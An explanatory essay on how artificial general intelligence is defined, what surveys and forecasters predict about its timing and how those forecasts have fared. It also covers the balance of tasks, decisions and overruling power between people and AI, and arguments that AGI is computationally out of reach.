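# Artificial general intelligence in decades or centuries: the long-timeline views, and how the balance between people and AI changes if it arrives

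## What counts as artificial general intelligence, and what the human–AI balance problem is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people across a wide range of domains. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Several companies are trying to build AGI. Some experts expect it within a few years, others expect it to take decades or centuries, and a few think it will never happen. People also disagree about the human–AI balance problem, the question of which tasks, decisions and powers people should keep and which they should hand to AI. The later AGI arrives, the longer people have to settle this question while they are still more capable than AI.

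Some people think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was vaguer when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Other specialists rejected the claim, according to *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), though much of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means.

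### Four definitions and what they do to the date

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which tasks count as economically valuable or how many make up "most".

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Requiring "every" task is much stricter than requiring "most", and "more cheaply" adds a cost condition, so a machine that matched a good surgeon at twice the price would fail. The definition of HLMI also varies between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, requires machines to do more than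 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A system that beat the median worker at 95% of tasks would meet this definition but not the 2024 one.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI" for AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. This is a higher standard than matching a typical employee, but it does not require the AI to do physical work.

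Transformative AI, unlike the other targets, is defined by its effect on the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, traces the term to a comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which AI is transformative if it causes a change at least that large. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A machine could meet every other definition but not this one if nobody used it.

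The effect of the choice of milestone on the date is easiest to see when the same group forecasts two milestones, because different forecasters also disagree about the technology. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, but even odds of "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation, only by 2116. The two milestones look nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, yet the forecasts are about 70 years apart. The survey team could not explain the gap, though they suggest that the word "occupation" may bring physical work to mind, or that respondents were thinking of when employers would actually automate. Some of the gap is therefore probably an effect of wording rather than a considered view of how long the last jobs will take to automate.

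The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues are less puzzling because the harder milestone gets the later date. In November 2026 they expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027. Such a system would be so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. The gap between the two milestones is small because, in their model, automated research speeds up later progress.

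Whether AGI has already arrived also depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family that measures task performance. Under the economic family, it could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results reveal little about the newest models, but the same evidence did lead to opposite answers under different definitions.

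One of the definitions that did not support the claim comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). In *A Definition of AGI*, they ask whether an AI matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapt tests that psychologists use on people and turn the results into a score on which 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, objects to using a human scale at all, arguing that machine intelligence may develop in directions of its own.

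The term is still useful despite its vagueness. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan for the cloud and rope themselves together before they reach it, even though no one will be able to name the step at which they entered. The concept is least useful when systems are close to qualifying, and Ord thinks that it is "already getting a bit misty": an article in *Nature* that February had argued that the best existing systems qualify. Vagueness also causes trouble when something depends on the exact moment AGI arrives. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft contained terms tied to AGI, which, as the software developer Simon Willison points out, meant that somebody had to know when it had been achieved. Brockman told reporters in September that the contractual trigger no longer existed.

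### Capability, use and social change

A forecast that defines AGI clearly can still mislead, because AGI could "arrive" in more than one sense. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, quite possibly only inside the company that built it. It is in use once firms and public bodies have worked it into ordinary products and routines. Society has changed once the effects show up at scale in productivity, employment or relations between states.

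AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will arrive, and economists mostly forecast when society will change. So a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right. The implied lag of 15 years is short compared with that of electricity. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software needs no new wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But that figure counts people who tried a product, which belongs to the middle stage, and we can't infer from it how soon output or employment will shift. Very capable AI might also shorten the lag by helping to deploy itself.

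The stages are easy to confuse, even for specialists. Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's 2116 date for full automation of labour as one that requires economic deployment, but the survey question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A proper timeline spreads probability over many years, though people usually quote a single year. F(t) is the probability a forecaster gives to AGI having arrived by the end of year t. The median is the year in which F reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the year in which F passes 10% to the year it passes 90%, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true date falls outside the interval.

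Grace and colleagues built such curves from three answers per person. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave their probabilities for set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The two formats should give the same result, but the median for HLMI was 17 years away among people who named years and 34 years away among people who gave probabilities, so a single survey median is less reliable than it looks.

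The curves are also skewed to the right. AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive any number of years from now, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and thins out in a long tail. Another reason for the tail came up in a comment exchange on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Computing power and human labour will probably grow more slowly in later years, so each of those years brings less progress and the remaining probability is spread over more of them.

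Ord illustrates the shape with an early 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates with Lifland and colleagues, but the curve is still a good example. His most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Taking "2030" to mean "between 2029 and 2031" would have badly understated his uncertainty.

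Because the curve has a long tail, its median date can move later without the forecaster changing his mind about anything. On the same curve, Ord reads off a 28% chance of arrival in the US presidential term that ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. If the AI has not arrived by January 2029, the remaining probability is 72%. Half of that is 36%, and the curve reaches 28 + 36 = 64% just after January 2033, so the median moves from 2030 to 2033. A predicted date that keeps receding is thus not enough to show that the forecast was bad. A curve this wide also fits almost any outcome, so a single outcome will do little to show that the forecast was good.

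The same kind of curve can include the chance that nobody ever builds AGI. If a forecaster puts that chance at 20%, the curve levels off at 80%. The average date is then meaningless, but the median still exists as long as the chance of "never" is below half. This is one reason to prefer medians, and a reason to ask for the rest of the curve too. Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away.

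Most timelines also depend on assumptions. Respondents to the survey were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who expects a great war or a treaty against AGI has reason to expect later dates.

### Tasks, decisions and the power to overrule

The balance problem has at least three levels, and an answer at one does not determine the answers at the others, so treating it as a single question is also a mistake.

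The lowest level is who does the task. With narrow AI, people split a job into pieces and hand over those a machine can manage, so the division of work depends on the machine's limits. With general AI, it has to depend on cost, law and preference instead, at least for cognitive tasks. Some of the forecasters' milestones concern this level. The "automated coder" milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

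The balance also depends on who makes the decision, which includes setting the goal, choosing between the options and judging the result. A narrow system typically supplies a score or a recommendation, and a person with wider knowledge decides what to do with it. A general system can weigh the wider considerations too, so the person may be approving conclusions that she could not have reached and cannot easily check.

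In the RAND study by Sarma and colleagues, the boundary between people and AI moved at the first level but not the second. Language models wrote most of the text, while the human authors supplied the outlines, made the substantive decisions and checked the facts. The checking was necessary because the drafts cited papers that did not exist. The team expects later systems to take over much of the coordination as well, which would start to move the boundary at the second level.

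The highest level is who holds the power to overrule an AI system, that is, to correct it, stop it or take a decision back. Overruling a narrow system mostly means switching it off and losing one function. Once a general system runs much of a company or a ministry, stopping it may mean stopping the institution, and the people in charge must first be able to recognise that something is wrong. It also matters who those people are. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for powerful systems to remain "subject to human control" and, separately, for power not to end up with a few companies, governments or individuals. An AI that perfectly obeyed one company would be under human control but could still concentrate power in that company.

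### Licklider's interim

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider addressed both the timing of advanced AI and the balance between people and machines in a single argument. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership between people and computers as close as that between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. When Licklider recorded his working hours in 1957, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He argued that machines could do these tasks better. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, evaluate the results and handle the rare situations for which the computer had no procedure.

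He contrasted this with systems that fell short of the full automation their designers had intended. Their remaining operators did whatever couldn't feasibly be automated, and were there "more to help than to be helped". So he already saw that people could stay in a system mainly to serve the machines.

Licklider did not think that the partnership would be permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then thought unique to it, and he was willing to concede that they would dominate thinking in the distant future. He was interested in the period before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500". Those figures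 put the end of the partnership anywhere from 1975 to 2465.

The timeline therefore determines how long the partnership between people and machines lasts. A division of labour that lasts 500 years is a lasting institution, worth designing with care. If it lasts only ten, it is a handover, and the terms on which it ends matter more than how well it works in the meantime. Licklider expected the interim to be the most creative period in human history and spent the rest of the essay on the memory, languages and displays it would need. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", but did not say who would set them afterwards.

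## What surveys and forecasters have predicted, and how they have fared

Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years looks cautious compared with other pioneers' predictions from the same decade. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later, Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both predictions were wrong by decades, and sceptics still cite them against people who expect AGI soon.

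Twenty years ago, a long timeline was the ordinary view. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints two older polls. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. Only 1% chose ten years, and the most common answer, from 25%, was more than 50 years. In 2006, at a conference for the 50th anniversary of AI research, 123 people answered a question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty expected it to take more than 50 years, and another 50 said it would never happen.

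### The main surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They invited the audiences of two sets of conferences, one on the philosophy of AI and one on AGI, along with the members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited living AI researchers. Among the 170 who replied, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040, and the medians of the four groups ranged from 2040 to 2050. The overall median leans early because 72 of the replies came from the AGI conferences, where 65% of those invited answered, compared with 29% of the most cited researchers. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers raised the mean to 2081. Another 28 people answered "never" for the 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their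 averages, which makes their date of 2075 for a 90% chance look firmer than it was.

The surveys by Grace and colleagues are more useful for tracking changes of opinion, because the team put nearly the same questions to published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median forecast for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060 between the first two surveys, then to 2047 in the third. Between 2022 and 2023, the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys. The team also invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but this did not seem to affect the answers much.

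Before that jump, forecasts had not moved steadily earlier. Among people who answered both the 2016 survey and the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, the combined median moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel of computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and about 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments on world events. For the panel's forecasts, AGI means a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before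 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The 2050 date applies only to the 80% of futures in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance within those futures reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The experts' curve for those futures rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so the overall median is about halfway between, at roughly 2057. This estimate is approximate because it treats the medians of a panel as if one person had given them.

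| Survey | Asked | What the machines must do | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 | 41 |
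| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, better than most professionals | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

The last column can be used to check an old complaint about AI forecasts. Müller and Bostrom, citing work by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the poor record of such predictions, remark that they tend to fall about 25 years ahead no matter when they are made. Perhaps 25 years is near enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. Three of the six rows fit this pattern closely, and the other three do not. The expected wait for HLMI also shrank by 21 years in the seven years between 2016 and 2023, which would not have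 happened if forecasters were just saying "25 years" out of habit.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, have shifted more than the researchers' have. According to Sarma and colleagues, the estimated wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five years from 2025, even for versions of the question that include robotics.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People also cite this result as evidence for long timelines, but the question did not cover when AGI would arrive. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more invention, and expects that invention in 2029, would have given the same answer.

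### Why similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

All three surveys by Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years between HLMI and full automation of labour, so the gap was not unique to 2023. One possible cause is the word "occupation", which may bring physical work to mind. The questionnaire also treated the two milestones differently. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than people thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

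The AI researchers most often named computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by jobs in science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. No manual trade made the top five categories, which suggests they were not thinking of physical work. Many of them seem to have thought that jobs like their own would be the last to go.

Some of the gap may also come from how the team turned the answers into a date. Respondents who gave probabilities for set years usually looked no further than 50 years ahead, so for them the team could reach 2116 only by extending the fitted curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and pooling such curves both require judgment. Averaging the curves gives sceptics a strong influence on the median. If four respondents in ten thought full automation almost impossible this century,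 the other six would have to give it an 83% chance for the average to reach 50%.

When a pooled curve rises slowly, small changes of opinion can also move the median a long way. The median shifts by roughly the change in probability divided by the slope of the curve. If the curve climbs by a quarter of a percentage point a year, twelve extra points of probability would make the median 48 years earlier, which is as far as the date for full automation moved between 2022 and 2023. Over the same period, the dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later.

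So a date like 2164 or 2116 deserves little weight as an estimate of when full automation will happen, but the respondents' doubt was real. On average they gave full automation less than an even chance within 50 years, and half of them had considered roughly that span directly.

### Who is making the forecast

Some differences between forecasts have no obvious basis in the technology. In the 2023 survey, researchers who earned their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others.

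Forecasts also vary with where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading AI companies. The gap between companies and the public is wider still. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. When an earlier team polled 21 people at an AGI conference in 2009, even they gave AI a 50% chance of Nobel-level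 research only by 2045.

Staff at AI companies see systems before the public does and work with them all day. They also chose to join a company that is betting on rapid progress, and many will profit if it comes. Readers cannot tell from their answers alone how much reflects knowledge and how much reflects bias, but comparing past forecasts with what happened can help.

### How recent forecasts turned out

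Nobody can score the forecasts of AGI yet, but many forecasts about particular abilities can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

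Todd's own forecasts are among the examples. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were bolder than those of most of the LEAP panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected. The superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion that July.

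Todd is not a neutral judge. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to review. Still, he reports his own misses, and most of the errors he found in other people's forecasts came from expecting AI to advance more slowly than it did. Forecasts about the wider economy were roughly right. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

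In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revised her forecast within two months of making it. She works at METR, which measures AI systems by their "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which a system succeeds half the time. In January 2026 the best measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if horizons that long could still be measured.

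That "if" matters because METR was running out of hard tasks, and the uncertainty range around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the new model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, so the improvement was not just a statistical quirk.

The LEAP panel made a similar mistake on a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the best system to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

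These misses should move estimates of AGI earlier, but by less than their number suggests, because they are not independent. One run of fast progress in mathematics and programming makes a dozen forecasts too slow at once. Todd attributes much of his own error to a single judgment. He did not know in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often split the difference between it and the older trend. A forecaster who now assumes that the fast trend will continue could be wrong in the opposite direction.

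The panel as a whole has revised its forecasts only modestly. It rates the expected importance of AI in 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose by 0.20 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39 to 7.89. Some individual forecasters have changed their forecasts much more. In November 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected revisions made after a new METR report, including those by the AI Futures Project and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

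### The Millennium Prize forecast

In September 2026 OpenAI used AI to solve one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. It showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). Several groups had forecast when AI would achieve such a result. The AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 put it 27 years away, later than any of the other 38 tasks on the list and ten years later than installing the electrical wiring in a new house. When the survey was repeated in December 2024 with more than 1,000 respondents, the median forecast, which Todd cites, was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

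In August and September 2025, 277 experts on the LEAP panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The wording of the question matters a lot here. The median estimates were 10%, 20% and 60%. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with the lowest quarter giving about 30% or less and the highest quarter about 81% or more.

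"Solve" here meant that the Clay Mathematics Institute had accepted the solution, which it does only after at least two years have passed since publication in a qualifying outlet and mathematicians have generally accepted the result. The September result therefore cannot settle the question before late 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so he gave that a 2% chance. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

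Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the Clay Institute accepts the solution by 2040, the median forecast of 60% will score (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and Mayland's 80% will score 0.04. The lowest quarter of experts, who gave 30% or less, will score 0.49 or more, much worse than if they had said 50%.

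The same experts may score well on the 2030 question without having judged AI correctly. The Clay Institute took more than seven years after publication to award its only prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture. If it takes that long again, the right answer for 2030 will be "no", and an expert who gave 10% will score 0.01, even though AI solved the problem a year after the survey. But the slow procedure doesn't justify a forecast of 30% for 2040, which left 15 years for the proof and its acceptance, so a forecast that low must have rested mainly on doubt about AI.

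The experts' written reasons support this. Those with high forecasts often relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, later reported to be Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. A rival company solved one first, about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. On this question, Hassabis's statement was a better guide than the sceptics' caution, which fits Todd's finding about company leaders.

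On Metaculus, 17 forecasters answered a harder version of the question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Before the result, their median forecast was December 2035, with about a one-in-four chance of a solution before 2030. They too expected a wait, but they gave an early solution a much higher chance than the AI researchers' median of 2054 might suggest.

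The sceptics on the LEAP panel had two further arguments that also turn up in debates about AGI. The first was that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, so another solution soon was unlikely. But those mathematicians had worked without much help from machines, so their record was a poor guide once machines could do the work. The second was that language models match patterns and cannot produce deep new ideas without an entirely different design. Some experts apply that argument to general intelligence as a whole and forecast that AGI will never arrive.

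## Arguments that AGI is out of practical reach

Most people who expect AGI very late, or never, are extrapolating from history or from the failings of current systems. A few scholars make a stronger claim, arguing from mathematics or biology that nobody can build AGI in any realistic amount of time, however much they spend. If one of these arguments were sound, the median survey forecasts would hardly matter.

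### Learning human behaviour from examples

The most ambitious of these arguments takes the form of a proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so human-like AI is possible in principle, but they deny that anyone can make it by training a machine on human data. They call the task "intractable", meaning that the time and data it needs grow explosively as situations become more complex.

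They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw error-free examples from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. She may use any method of machine learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet, and a program that does the job is guaranteed to exist. Situations are strings of n bits, and her program has to fit within a memory limit K. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set that people might show in situation s, her program A succeeds when

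Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the chance that the program responds to a random situation as a person might. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², guessing succeeds 25% of the time and the program needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia needs only a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

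Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their "Ingenia Theorem" states that no method can solve it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ, a typical growth rate for an intractable problem, is about 10³⁰.

The proof links AI-by-Learning to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. Despite the large difference between the two cases, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that no efficient method can do this, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no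 efficient solutions.

Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed. Anyone could treat each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour", and give the pairs to the method. They could run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh pairs and keep the best one. With enough runs, the best program would clearly beat chance if a perfect predictor exists, but it could not do so if no good predictor exists. Its score would therefore settle Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, the fast method cannot exist.

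Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which look human only until someone tests them rigorously. Building a mind one ability at a time would not help, because an efficient way to make and join the parts would also be an efficient way to make the whole, which their theorem rules out. The theorem holds even if human thinking takes little computing power, because the difficulty is in finding the right program.

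### The assumption about the data

The proof's weak point is that it allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas in the story of Dr Ingenia, D is human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction and the method can exist. The proof shows only that no method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce, which computer scientists had accepted since the 1980s.

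Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The proof still applies because nothing in the mathematics refers to people. It would then show that machines cannot feasibly learn to label these photographs, but they learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

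A problem that is intractable in general can still be easy in the cases that matter. One example is deciding whether a logical formula can be true. No known method is fast for every formula, but formulas with only two terms in each clause are easy. Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges and objects rather than random dots. A learning system whose design suits that structure can succeed where a blind search would fail, as the networks that first mastered ImageNet did. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is one of the hard cases.

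One possible defence is that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample it efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this still admits data that no one has shown to occur in human life, such as the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. Another defence is that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a scrambling function. But if the data include their intermediate steps, the learning problem may become easy, and if not, it may be hard for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For example, neither a machine nor a human colleague can predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key.

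Van Rooij and her co-author Olivia Guest have since restated the theorem without answering this objection. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. They did narrow their claim about existing systems before publication. In the preprint, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human thought and behaviour in any reliable way. In the published article, they wrote that these systems cannot "realistically" do so in any reliable "domain-general" way, which leaves room for success at particular tasks.

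Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and human behaviour could still turn out to be too hard to learn. Children are some evidence against this, since they learn to behave like the people around them within a couple of decades. But they start with brains that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape, so their success shows that a well-prepared learner can do it but doesn't show that engineers know how to prepare one. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a 2026 survey of skeptical arguments, similarly concludes that even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from proof, often because they concern the worst case rather than the typical one.

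The theorem is about whether an AI behaves like people, not whether it copies the brain or does a job equally well. A chess program gets no credit for a winning move that no person would consider, because that move is outside B_s. Even a sound version of the theorem would therefore not rule out an AI that worked as well as people but behaved differently. Such a system could learn from whether its answers are right instead of from human examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), learns to prove theorems largely in this way. When its ordinary search fails on a new problem, it generates variants of that problem and trains on them before trying again.

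Observations can't refute a theorem, but they can show that it doesn't apply to human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI performance cannot scale up to situations of real-world complexity. METR's time-horizon measurements are some evidence against this, because AI has been completing longer and longer software tasks. The evidence is incomplete, since task length is not the same as the theorem's n and software is only one kind of work. Van Rooij and colleagues also maintain that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard of beating chance. This is hard to accept for conversation, because a random string of characters is almost never a sensible reply, while a language model's reply usually is.

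Proponents of the intractability argument add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. If every good result counts as a sign of a weak test, no result could prove them wrong. It would be fairer for them to choose a broad set of tests and a pass mark in advance. If an AI passed, and kept passing as the situations became more complex without needing vastly more computing resources, the intractability argument could no longer be defended as a claim about human behaviour.

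### Minds as complex systems

Van Rooij and colleagues allow that a computer could run a mind in principle, but Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book first appeared in 2022, and the second edition keeps its core argument. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) chose it as the best book-length case against the view that AI will soon doom the world.

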